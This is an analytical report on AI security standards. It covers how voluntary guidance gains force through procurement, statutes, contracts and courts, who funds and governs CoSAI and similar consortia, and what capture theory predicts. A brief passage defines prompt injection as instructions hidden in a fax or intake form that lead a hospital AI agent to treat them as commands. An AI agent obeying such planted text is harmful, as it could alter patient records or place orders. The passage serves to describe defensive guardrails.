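# Who writes AI security standards, and whose interests industry consortia serve

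## How voluntary AI security guidance comes to bind

AI security standards set requirements or methods for protecting AI systems against attack, misuse and malfunction. Most are voluntary. Government agencies and international standards bodies write some of them, but groups of companies write a large share, and many of those companies sell AI or products meant to secure it. A hospital can usually ignore these standards without breaking the law, but it may still have to follow them because a buyer, legislature, insurer or court can attach consequences to ignoring them.

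The Los Angeles County Department of Mental Health's *DMH AI (Artificial Intelligence) Policy* (2025), for example, requires a company that wants to supply the department with an AI tool to submit an assessment by an independent, "recognized" assessor. The assessor must attest, among other things, that the tool fits the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, a US government agency) and that the vendor has dealt with the known issues in the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs (large language models, the kind of system behind AI chatbots). OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose contributors publish free advice on software flaws. County staff review the documents before anyone signs or renews a contract, and a vendor that fails to provide them may lose its existing contract. Management and Gartner, a private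 advisory firm, approved the policy in October 2025, though its cover still gives the effective date as "TBD".

OWASP's list describes ten kinds of weakness and suggests remedies. Its contributors did not write it as a contract term, and it includes no test that a product can pass or fail, yet the county is in effect asking an assessor to certify compliance with it. Because the policy also leaves "recognized" undefined, the result depends a good deal on which assessor the vendor hires.

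### What a security standard asks of an AI agent

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that can independently take actions towards complex goals with only limited human oversight. It opens with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost over $1,000 at a newspaper's office.

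The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) covers AI agents that query patient records, trigger orders and send messages. The council is a US coalition of hospitals, insurers, device makers and technology firms that advises the government on threats to the sector. The guide points out that a clinician can ignore a bad recommendation, but an agent may have changed a record or placed an order before anyone notices. An attacker can cause this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read, such as a fax or a patient's intake form, so that the agent treats them as commands.

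Guardrails are controls around a model that filter or block its inputs, outputs or actions. An input check looks for hidden instructions in the fax. An output check might compare a drafted dose with a drug reference, and an action control holds the order until a clinician approves it.

A security standard for agents specifies which of these controls must exist, how strict they must be and who has to test them. The council's guide has six principles. An agent gets only the access its task needs, so one that drafts clinical notes holds no credentials for ordering drugs. A person approves consequential actions, and approves each one individually where the risk is critical. The hospital logs every action in enough detail to reconstruct it later. It must also be able to stop an agent halfway through a sequence, and must test this at least once a year. Where several agents work together, none may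 gain access by calling on another with wider permissions. No agent may change its own instructions or tools. Much of this is hard to measure, and the guide does not specify, for instance, how many injection attempts an input check has to catch.

### From advice to harmonised standard

The council's guides and the OWASP list are guidance, meaning published advice without formal requirements, even where the text includes the word "must". A consortium specification is more exact because it sets technical details that products have to match. A group of companies, usually paying fees, agrees on these details, as device makers did for Bluetooth and USB. A formal standard comes from a body with recognised consensus procedures, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A harmonised standard is a European formal standard that the European Commission has requested to support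 a particular law, and it carries a legal benefit that the other types lack. NIST's framework is also voluntary guidance, but it fits none of the industry categories because a government agency wrote it.

An ISO standard starts when a member proposes a topic and the committee votes on whether to take it up. Members then name experts to a working group, which often starts from a text one of them has brought. The committee comments on successive drafts before the national standards bodies vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, adds that national delegations have equal votes, that committees act on members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda, and that they typically revise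 a standard only every five years. ISO also sells most of its standards, so a small clinic has to pay to read them.

ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, define "consensus" as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take everyone's views into account. The agreement need not be unanimous. A group that never joined the committee cannot oppose anything, and a member's opposition counts only if it is sustained, which in practice means attending meeting after meeting.

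Government agencies usually publish a draft and invite comment from anyone, but consortia and councils set their own procedures, which can be much lighter. The council behind the hospital guide has almost 500 member organisations, and the guide lists ten people as its primary authors. NIST (2026), by contrast, released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including agents, on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. It intends the taxonomy to inform other standards, and in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) it likewise promises voluntary guidelines "to inform industry-led standardization". So even drafts open to public comment serve partly as input to standards that industry will finish.

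### How a voluntary text acquires force

Voluntary guidance most visibly becomes binding when a law refers to it. A Texas statute on data breaches lists acceptable cybersecurity frameworks, including several NIST publications, the ISO/IEC 27000 series and the Critical Security Controls of the Center for Internet Security, a private non-profit. Companies with 20 to 99 employees have to implement the first tier of those controls, according to the Center's *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State*. In return, a company that follows a recognised framework faces less exposure to punitive damages when customers sue over a breach, according to Spencer Fane's *Texas Cybersecurity Safe Harbor for Small and Mid-Sized Businesses*.

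That is a modest reward. *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, ranks the Texas version as the weakest of its kind; Ohio, by contrast, gives companies with appropriate controls a defence against tort claims. The firm also expects plaintiffs to argue that a programme "conforms" only at 100% compliance. The statute concerns ordinary data security, not AI agents, but its drafting matters for any text that a legislature might adopt this way. It refers to the "current version" of each framework, so when the Center for Internet Security revises its controls, the content of Texas law changes without a vote in the legislature.

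The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A provider may choose another method, but must then show that it is good enough, which costs money and carries risk. The standard stays voluntary in name, but following it becomes the cheapest way to comply. A joint committee of the European standards bodies is still writing the AI standards. EU legislators have meanwhile postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents may not count as high-risk at all, and warn that industry involvement in writing the standards could dilute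 the constraints on agents.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) find the same dependence in almost all government efforts to regulate AI, which have turned to standard-setters outside government. They call the result a "democratic deficit" because many of the choices involve values, such as how much risk to accept for how much efficiency, and voters cannot hold a standards committee to account. Clark works at Anthropic, so this criticism also comes from within the industry.

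Public procurement can make voluntary guidance binding without a new law. The Los Angeles policy is an example, and the county has paired it with a checklist for its contract providers, the Los Angeles County Department of Mental Health's *DMH AI (Artificial Intelligence) Assessment*. Providers answer the checklist's question on prompt injection themselves, with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", so it is a less demanding way than the policy to enforce much the same advice. Lawyers at Pillsbury think NIST's work on agents may influence procurement requirements and the checks that buyers run on vendors.

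Private contracts also make voluntary guidance binding, but out of public view. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) offers sample clauses in which the vendor promises security controls "meeting or exceeding" either SOC 2, an audit scheme from the American accountants' institute, or the framework of HITRUST, a private body that certifies security in the health sector. A draft HITRUST requirement on AI security cites two OWASP documents, an ISO/IEC standard and guidelines from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. If a hospital's contract calls for certification against that requirement, a vendor that doesn't follow advice volunteers published for free could be in breach of contract.

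Hospitals have a reason to want such clauses. Most AI vendors explicitly disclaim any warranty that the output is accurate, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist*. Buyers who cannot get a warranty of accuracy will settle for a promise about controls.

Insurance is a less certain route. An insurer can ask about specific controls before it sells a policy, and a customer that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the US insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had wrongly attested that it used multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to check whether their policies exclude AI-related claims or require them to disclose AI deployments. This advice is weak evidence that insurers already require customers to follow any AI guidance.

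Courts can also use a published text as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A patient injured by an AI agent's error could point to the council's guide and ask why the hospital had no human approval step, and a hospital that had followed the guide could cite it in defence. Neither argument is conclusive, because industry custom is only evidence of reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence demands.

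The guide's wording allows this use. Its disclaimer says that using the document is "not required", but a note on the same page advises adopters to turn every "must" into an enforceable internal requirement. The College of American Pathologists' *New guide addresses cybersecurity risks in health care AI* (2026) points out that the council has no regulatory authority. However, a federal health office has announced the guide as a resource for organisations covered by the US health privacy law, according to the American Society of Retina Specialists' *ONC Announces New AI-Cybersecurity Governance Framework for Healthcare*, and a lawyer could cite that endorsement. For AI agents in late 2026, contracts and procurement probably do more than statutes or courts to make guidance binding, because they require only a buyer with enough leverage.

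### Three ways a text can come out skewed

If these documents bind people who had no part in writing them, it matters whether the writers' interests shape the result. Capture means steering a rule, or the people who make it, towards the interests of those the rule is meant to constrain, at the public's expense. Participation bias is the skew that arises when those who can afford to take part differ from those affected. First-mover advantage is what someone gains by supplying the first draft or the first widely used design.

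All three could produce the same wording in a guide. For example, a guide might make the hospital solely responsible for logging an agent's actions and place no duty on the vendor. This would be capture if vendors knew that a duty on their side would protect patients at reasonable cost and kept it out anyway. Minutes or earlier drafts would support that reading if they showed that vendors removed such a duty without a technical answer to the objections. A reason that independent engineers accept, such as that only the hospital can see the relevant records, would count against it. Clauses that cost the authors money would also count against it, unless they also keep smaller rivals out of the market.

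Participation bias requires no bad intent. Perhaps rural hospitals could not spare anyone for a year of calls, and the people who did attend wrote what made sense in their own circumstances. Paying for the missing groups to attend would test whether their absence skewed the text. Their absence was at least part of the cause if the text then changes, but not if those groups want the same wording.

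Another possible explanation is first-mover advantage, where a vendor arrives with a finished draft built around its own product and everyone else edits it. If so, final texts should stay close to first drafts, even when a university or hospital wrote them, and a vendor that supplies the draft should gain sales or avoid a costly redesign. Committees that regularly rewrite their opening drafts, or adopt better proposals that arrive late, would be evidence against this explanation. The number of vendors taking part is consistent with all three explanations, so it cannot distinguish them by itself.

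### Who wrote a text, and whether the text is bad

Ed Gaudet of Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, co-led both of the council's guides. A hospital executive helped lead each guide, and a Google employee co-led the second. Censinet now tells customers that the April guide on vendors is starting to look like "the new minimum bar". The company has an obvious interest in what that guide requires, because it sells software for meeting those requirements.

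The quality of the text is a separate question from who wrote it. Some sample clauses in the April guide restrict AI vendors. They bar training on a hospital's data without written consent and let the hospital delay or reject updates. Others favor vendors. One requires the vendor's written approval for live use of the tool, and another treats security assessments and performance benchmarks as confidential, which could keep hospitals from sharing test results with each other. A reader can judge each clause without knowing who proposed it by comparing what it would do in an incident with what a feasible alternative would do.

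Evidence about authors (funding, votes, employers) therefore cannot show that a standard is bad, though it gives a reason to examine the standard more closely. Nor does a sound standard prove that the process behind it was sound. That process still matters after publication, because the same people will usually write the next version. Where a law or contract refers to the current version, as the Texas statute does, whoever controls the revision can change an obligation that others have already accepted.

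## Who funds and steers the AI security consortia

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is the easiest to examine of the groups that write security guidance for AI agents, because its rules, fees and board members are public. OASIS Open hosts it and is a non-profit consortium whose members write software and data standards, some of which go on to ISO. According to OASIS Open (2024), CoSAI began at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2024 with fourteen founding sponsors. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal joined at the top tier, and Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz joined at the ordinary tier. PayPal was the only founding sponsor that was clearly a deployer, meaning an organisation that mainly uses other companies' AI.

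Google did much of the early organising. Venables, writing as head of information security at Google Cloud, said in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that "We've been working to pull this coalition together over the past year." Google had published its own Secure AI Framework a year earlier, and Venables argued that companies needed a forum for working together to put any such framework into practice. CoSAI's charter (2024) keeps the two efforts separate but allows Google to contribute material from its framework, and gives every other member the same right. The board's first two co-chairs were David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco. The current roster marks only Santos as co-chair.

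### The price of a vote

An organisation gets a seat on CoSAI's governing board by paying annual dues. In CoSAI's *Join Us*, the top tier, "premier", costs $70,000. General sponsors pay according to their number of employees:

| Sponsor | Annual dues |
|---|---|
| Premier | $70,000 |
| 2,000 or more employees | $31,500 |
| 500–1,999 | $19,000 |
| 100–499 | $12,500 |
| 10–99 | $6,300 |
| Fewer than 10 | $2,600 |
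| Non-profit trade association, academic body, local government agency, or national agency from a developing economy | $1,300 |

Every sponsor gets one vote, whatever it pays. For the price of one premier sponsorship, 26 companies with fewer than ten employees could each buy a vote equal to Google's. This makes it hard to argue that the largest companies simply buy control of the board, though it lets small security companies gain influence cheaply.

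The discount is less helpful to the organisations that would have to follow the guidance. A large non-profit hospital, for example, is neither a trade association nor a government agency, so unless it can join as an academic body, it apparently pays the same $31,500 as Amazon.

Sponsors vote on specifications, choose chairs and decide when to send finished work to ISO and similar bodies. They also get publicity. CoSAI's list of benefits includes the chance to "attract prospects" by promoting a sponsor's use cases on its website, and OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project* describes the premier tier as suited to companies that "want to grow their market". Premier sponsors may also direct up to $20,000 of their dues to a service of their choice, if the board approves.

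Some companies may therefore join mainly for the marketing. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find software flaws, has its chief marketing officer on the board. In OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025), Opal Security said it was "deeply invested in securing AI's future" because its product helps customers track agents. A company that joins to find customers has a commercial interest in which controls the guidance recommends, though it may not try to change the guidance.

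### Who holds the 44 board seats

CoSAI's *Leadership Team* listed 44 organisations on 23 November 2026, of which nine were premier sponsors and 35 were other members. The table sorts them by main business.

| Type | Organisations | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 5 | 11% |
| Cloud, chip or general IT company | Amazon, Cisco, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Lenovo, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Red Hat | 9 | 20% |
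| Security vendor | Adversa AI, Alice, CompFly AI, Cranium, EQTY Lab, HackerOne, Harden, Highflame, Irregular, Operant AI, Pi, Pretxt, QuilrAI, SailPoint, Sovereign AI Security Labs, Trend Micro, TuxCare, Zenity | 18 | 41% |
| Consultancy or venture studio | EY, GenLab, VE3 | 3 | 7% |
| Deployer | Humana, PayPal, Thomson Reuters | 3 | 7% |
| Academic or research institute | Ben-Gurion University, Duke University, Fraunhofer AISEC, Technical University of Munich, University of Quebec in Outaouais | 5 | 11% |
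| Civil society | CyberPeace | 1 | 2% |

Companies that sell AI, computing or security therefore hold 5 + 9 + 18 = 32 of the 44 seats, or 73%. Some of the sorting is debatable. Amazon, Huawei, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA also build models, but moving them to the first row would not change the total. Thomson Reuters builds AI into products it sells, and the three consultancies sell advice on technology. If these four also count as sellers, the total is 36, or 82%.

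No hospital, patient group, trade union or government agency has a seat on the board. Humana is a health insurer. SailPoint's representative, Jennings Aske, used to run information security at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital, so the board has some hospital experience, but SailPoint sells security software.

One vote per sponsor also doesn't mean one vote per corporate group. IBM owns Red Hat, and each has a seat.

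How far the sellers' majority matters depends on the decision. In OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022), a specification needs a "special majority" of the board. OASIS defines this as yes votes from at least two-thirds of eligible voters and no votes from at most a quarter. With 44 voters, that means at least 30 in favour and no more than 11 against. The 32 sellers can supply the yes votes by themselves. The other twelve organisations could block them, but only if all twelve voted no, consultancies included. The deployers, academics and CyberPeace have nine votes between them, which is too few. (The rules also give a vote to an expert from the steering committee, whom the roster doesn't identify. The thresholds are the same with 45 voters.)

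This assumes sellers vote together, and often they may not. A model developer might prefer guidance that makes the deployer responsible for an agent's mistakes, while a security vendor gains from guidance that recommends more monitoring, whoever has to buy it. The two could easily disagree about a rule requiring safer models, since safer models might need fewer add-on products. They have less reason to disagree about a duty that falls on a deployer, such as a hospital.

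The membership also changes. Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI, Snyk and Zscaler were premier sponsors in mid-2025 but are not on the current roster. Humana and Meta have since joined that tier. Of the fourteen founding sponsors, all but Chainguard and Wiz still have seats.

### The steering committee and the limits of its work

The board decides which subjects CoSAI works on. CoSAI currently has four workstreams, on the AI software supply chain, preparing defenders, risk governance and agent design. A technical steering committee writes their roadmaps, picks their leaders and votes on finished work before it reaches the board.

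Money matters more on the committee than on the board. Under the committee rules that CoSAI (2024) adopted and revised in October 2025, every premier or founding sponsor may appoint a member, but other general sponsors may not. The current roster has nine premier sponsors and seven founding sponsors outside that tier, so sponsors could fill 16 seats. The board appoints people from outside the sponsors to at most one seat per workstream, which currently allows four. Finished work needs approval from a simple majority of the whole committee, and sponsors' appointees would have 16 of the 20 votes if every seat were filled.

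Under this rule, Thomson Reuters, a general sponsor that joined after the launch, can vote on the board but can't appoint anyone to the committee that shapes the work before the board votes. Humana, also a deployer, can appoint a committee member because it pays for the premier tier.

CoSAI says the appointed seats are for academic, non-profit and government bodies. In its second-year review, CoSAI (2026) welcomed three non-profits to the committee: OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance. These groups bring in people from outside the sponsors, but they also have industry ties. IBM and Meta, both premier sponsors, launched the AI Alliance in 2023, and the Cloud Security Alliance has many cloud and security companies as members.

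CoSAI's technical steering committee must choose its representative on the board from the non-sponsor seats, which stops a sponsor from gaining a second board vote that way. Its co-chairs may come from sponsors, and both do. The committee elected J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as co-chairs in October 2024, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024), and CoSAI still lists them on the committee's page. Rao also holds IBM's seat on the governing board.

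The *Board of Directors* of OASIS Open, which hosts CoSAI, lists nine directors. Three of them also represent sponsors on CoSAI's board: Sarah Liang of EY, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Daniel Rohrer of NVIDIA. A fourth director works at Microsoft. OASIS members elect these directors openly, so the overlap is not improper. But the OASIS staff who check whether specifications conform to the rules and hear complaints from people shut out of meetings answer to an organisation that CoSAI's sponsors help to run.

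The founders also limited CoSAI's scope in a way that later members will struggle to change. Its charter covers attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft, but leaves out hallucinations, bias and harmful content, among other topics. For example, if a hospital's AI agent changes a patient's dose, the problem is within scope if an attacker caused it with instructions hidden in a fax, but not if the model made up the dose, even though the harm to the patient is the same.

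This boundary is defensible, since defending against an attacker takes different skills from reducing ordinary errors. It also spares model developers on the board from negotiating a standard on one of their products' best-known defects. OASIS's rules allow the board to clarify or narrow the binding scope, but not to widen it. So a hospital that joined and persuaded every other sponsor still couldn't get a CoSAI standard on hallucinated drug doses, and would have to start a new project or go elsewhere.

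### Rules on conflicts of interest

Several OASIS rules limit what a sponsor can gain from a specification. Board members promise not to enforce patents that anyone following it would have to infringe. The board can't name one company's product as the exclusive or privileged way to implement it. CoSAI also bans sales pitches at its meetings, and no legal entity may have more than one vote on the steering committee.

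The patent promise is especially valuable to small companies and buyers, because it stops a sponsor from putting its own invention into a standard and then charging everyone to use it.

Neither the OASIS project rules nor CoSAI's committee rules require representatives to step aside when a text affects their employer's product. An employee of a company that sells agent monitoring can help write and vote on a recommendation to monitor agents. A strict ban on such participation would be hard to apply in a group where nearly everyone with relevant knowledge works for a company with something to sell. Disclosure would be easier to require. OASIS already requires contributors who represent an organisation to name it, but they don't have to say which of its products a proposal would help.

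### How the other groups compare

Companies founded several new alliances in the summer and autumn of 2026, and most have published much less about their governance than CoSAI has. Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to what, began the Blueprint Alliance in September. Campus Technology's *Industry Alliance Targets Common Security Model for AI Agents* (2026) calls it a "vendor coalition built on an Okta-developed blueprint", and Lagonsin's *Okta-led alliance unveils blueprint for AI agent security* (2026) describes the founders as Okta and a group of technology companies. A Taiwanese report, 林's *AI Agent 安全新標準 跨產業聯盟力推企業通用模型* (2026), gives the number of vendors as twelve, from cloud computing, security, data and applications. They plan to extend Okta's framework, test whether their products can exchange security warnings, and publish the results. The report doesn't mention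 fees, voting rules or seats for deployers.

Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance is larger and also has a political aim. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses*, reports that more than 40 technology companies launched it in July to develop open-source security tools, and that they also opposed calls to restrict access to open AI models. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it has a commercial interest in that position, whatever its merits. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, reports that some prominent companies did not join.

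Within about ten days the alliance had over 120 members and a proposal for sharing information about AI security incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft that promises independent governance in which no single vendor can control the findings. If the final version keeps this protection, it would be stronger than any in CoSAI's rules, though several vendors could still control the findings together. Companies would report incidents in confidence, which may persuade more of them to report but would prevent outsiders from checking the exchange's conclusions against the evidence.

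The AI Trust and Security Consortium describes itself as "independent" and "peer-governed" in a press release issued by a vendor, Trust3 AI (*AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards*, 2026). Its membership rule is unusual in that, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), it admits at most 50 people, all senior managers accountable for AI governance in their own organisations. If applied strictly, this rule could produce a group run mostly by deployers. However, one of the first three members named is Ulf Mattsson, who founded the data-security company Protegrity. A body of 50 chosen executives can also easily leave out small organisations.

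The older groups differ more from one another. The table includes CoSAI for comparison. A dash means the information is unknown, so the group may well have a rule on the point.

| Group | Who started it | Money | Who decides | Access to drafts | Guard against conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Google and 13 other sponsors, 2024 | Dues of $1,300 to $70,000 | One board vote per sponsor, plus one expert | Public repositories | Patent promise; no duty to step aside in its project rules |
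| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Security volunteers, 2023 | Company sponsors and the OWASP foundation | Volunteer project leaders | Open working groups | OWASP does not endorse commercial products |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Security professionals, 2009; AI initiative in 2023 with leading AI and cloud companies | Corporate members, training and certification | Staff and working groups, with an advisory committee | Public comment on many drafts | — |
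| Agentic AI Foundation | Linux Foundation, with projects from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, 2025 | Company dues in tiers | Board controls budget and admits projects; each project makes its technical decisions | Public repositories | Projects keep technical autonomy from the board |
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | Member companies | Member companies, all developers of advanced models | Mainly finished reports | — |
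| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nvidia and more than 40 companies, 2026 | — | — | Public call for input on SAFE | SAFE draft bars control by one vendor |
| Blueprint Alliance | Okta and other vendors, 2026 | — | — | Plans to publish test results | — |
| AI Trust and Security Consortium | Announced by Trust3 AI, 2026 | — | "Peer-governed", at most 50 members | — | Members must be accountable for AI governance at their own organisation |

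The Agentic AI Foundation comes closest to separating funding from technical decisions. Its paying members choose which projects to support, while each project's maintainers decide what goes into it. Companies can still gain influence by employing the maintainers. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI also each contributed a design that already had users.

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that develop the most advanced models and doesn't claim to represent everyone, so readers know whose view its reports express. It is harder to tell whose view a group with a broader membership, such as the Cloud Security Alliance, expresses. The Alliance's *Industry Leadership* describes an executive advisory committee that draws on AI labs, cloud providers, government and independent experts, but an advisory seat may not carry a vote.

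Many companies belong to several of these groups. The Frontier Model Forum's four founders all have seats on CoSAI's board, as do Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum in 2024. The consortia also meet through a forum called MOSAIC, whose founding participants include OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI and NIST, according to SANS Institute, which trains security staff. SANS's chief AI officer said the forum was needed because students who ask which framework to follow "get different answers from their respected sources".

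This coordination should help a hospital that would otherwise have to reconcile half a dozen documents. It also makes agreement between the documents less informative. If three consortia recommend the same control, they may all be reflecting the views of the same few companies.

### How much an unpaid contributor can do

CoSAI responds to concerns about its funding mainly by saying that sponsors pay for the administration while anyone may do the technical work. On its GitHub page, CoSAI writes, "Technical participation is free and open to all developers." Its documents are also free, unlike most ISO standards, and their licence lets anyone copy, adapt and republish them with credit.

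OASIS requires projects to hold technical discussions on publicly visible tools and forbids anyone to delete a contribution, even if the project rejects it. Researchers can therefore look for proposals that failed, which is much harder in a closed committee. Neither workstream leaders nor maintainers (the editors who accept or reject changes) have to work for a sponsor.

Under OASIS Open's handbook for such projects, anyone with a free GitHub account can comment or report a problem, and someone who signs a licence agreement can also propose text. But the board approves releases, elects the chair, appoints maintainers and submits work to formal standards bodies.

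A hospital pharmacist might want CoSAI to recommend that vendors, as well as hospitals, keep logs of an agent's actions. She can suggest this in a public comment within minutes. To submit the wording on the hospital's behalf, she needs the hospital to sign an agreement as well, including a promise about patents. OASIS must decline her text if the hospital doesn't sign, so she will probably have to wait for the hospital's legal department.

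Her proposal then goes through what CoSAI calls lazy consensus, in which a change passes unless someone objects. Contributors should get at least seven working days to comment. At this stage she has the same standing as a Microsoft engineer and can object to the engineer's proposals, but the engineer may well be following the discussion as part of the job.

Lazy consensus ends when the document is ready for publication. By then, the workstream's leaders are expected to have secured contributors' agreement, which gives the pharmacist some leverage if she still objects. The steering committee and the board then have five days to review the text. The committee votes, and the board has another three to five days to raise objections. OASIS separately requires fourteen days' notice to contributors before the board acts on a formal release. The pharmacist has no vote at these stages, and the board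 could drop her logging clause even after every contributor had accepted it.

The licence would still let her publish her own version. But that version would lack CoSAI's name and a route to becoming an OASIS or ISO standard, which are what would persuade a buyer to put the text into a contract.

CoSAI therefore has a strong case that unpaid contributors can take part, but a weak case that sponsors don't control its work. Its best further evidence would be a record of unpaid contributors winning arguments against sponsors. If such cases are common, the public archives should contain some.

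### Why seats do not identify the authors

A board roster shows who can approve a document, but many board members may never write any of it. CoSAI's public repositories are better evidence of who does the writing, although GitHub records who uploaded a change, not necessarily who wrote it. The record shows one author if a workstream's leader types in a paragraph that six people argued over in a meeting, or if an employee uploads ten pages that a company drafted internally.

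CoSAI's rules allow drafting in tools other than GitHub, so the earliest and most influential versions may never appear there. Meeting notes are only a partial substitute, because OASIS requires them to record the outcome, not the argument. The licence agreements can link many contributors to their employers. A researcher could use these agreements, the surviving drafts and any earlier company documents to begin to trace who supplied a particular sentence.

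## What economic theory predicts when sellers write the standard

If a researcher traced a sentence in a CoSAI document to a vendor, they would still need to find out whether the vendor gained from it and why nobody removed it. Economists have studied both questions for decades, mostly in government regulation and in technical standards for products such as modems. Their models specify the conditions that must hold for sellers to profit from writing the rules, but they can't establish what happened in a particular committee.

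### Concentrated gains, scattered losses

Suppose a draft standard for AI agents requires everyone to keep logs in one vendor's format. The clause would bring that vendor $5 million but cost 100,000 users $100 each to convert their records, or $10 million in all, for a net loss of $5 million. Suppose also that taking part in the committee costs $50,000 a year. That figure matches an estimate, cited in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009), of about what a medium to large company that uses standards spends each year on each body it joins.

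The vendor attends because it can spend $50,000 to gain $5 million. No user attends, because even a user who was sure of winning would spend $50,000 to save $100. So the clause passes. Both sides would be better off if the users paid the vendor $6 million to drop it, but somebody would first have to collect $60 from each of 100,000 people.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why that collection tends to fail. Olson (2008) summarises the argument in *Collective Action*. A benefit that reaches a whole group also reaches the members who did nothing to obtain it. If two equal firms share an interest, each gets half the benefit of its own effort. In a group of a million, each member gets a millionth, so a self-interested member leaves the work to others. Small groups can solve this problem by bargaining, but large ones need "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on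 whether a member contributed, such as the insurance and journals that professional associations offer. CoSAI's offer to promote its sponsors to potential customers works in the same way. Patients have nothing comparable, and Olson observes that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers.

Stigler applied similar reasoning to the state in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and designs it mainly for its own benefit. The industry usually wants control over entry most, because a cash subsidy would attract new firms to share it. Voters rarely object, because a policy that costs each of them a little isn't worth the effort of learning about.

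One of Stigler's cases was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, a technical rule meant to protect roads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks. They also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, as a state concerned only with protecting its roads would have done. The limits therefore reflected both private interests and a public purpose.

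Economists no longer accept the strongest form of Stigler's theory. An essay in ProMarket's 2021 series on the fiftieth anniversary of his 1971 article credits him with asking the right questions, but another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. The theory also has trouble explaining deregulation and the consumer and environmental rules that industries fought. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now identify the article with it.

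The theory also needs adjusting before it applies to a consortium, because Stigler was explaining how industries use the state's power to coerce, and CoSAI has no such power. The log format clause doesn't burden users who can ignore it, so the argument gets stronger as guidance becomes more binding.

The example also depends on the losses being small and widely spread. If ten hospital chains split the same $10 million loss equally, each would lose $1 million, and spending $50,000 to attend would be worthwhile for any chain with more than a 5% chance of defeating the clause. Stigler expected this kind of resistance. He found that states were less likely to license occupations whose members mostly worked for businesses, which had the means and the motive to object. Finally, the example assumes that no other vendor loses, but a rival with its own log format would have a strong reason to attend.

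### Why a seller might want an expensive rule

A dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, so its support for the rule isn't proof of good faith. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market in which one dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals follow it. If a new rule raises everyone's costs, the small firms produce less and the dominant firm can charge more. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge, at its old level of output, rises by more than its own average cost. It doesn't have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war, and its rivals don't have to go bankrupt. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

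Their formal model covers costs that grow with each unit sold. But much of the expense of a security standard is fixed. An independent audit, for example, costs about the same whether a vendor has ten customers or a thousand. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, extend the argument to fixed costs and find that more firms can use the strategy.

Suppose two vendors sell AI agents to 1,000 hospitals, and a new standard requires an annual audit that costs each vendor $2.5 million. The smaller vendor earns only $2 million a year, so it leaves the market.

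| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals the large vendor serves | 800 | 1,000 |
| Its earnings per hospital | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Its audit cost | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Its profit | $8 million | $9.5 million |
| The small vendor's profit | $2 million | $0 |

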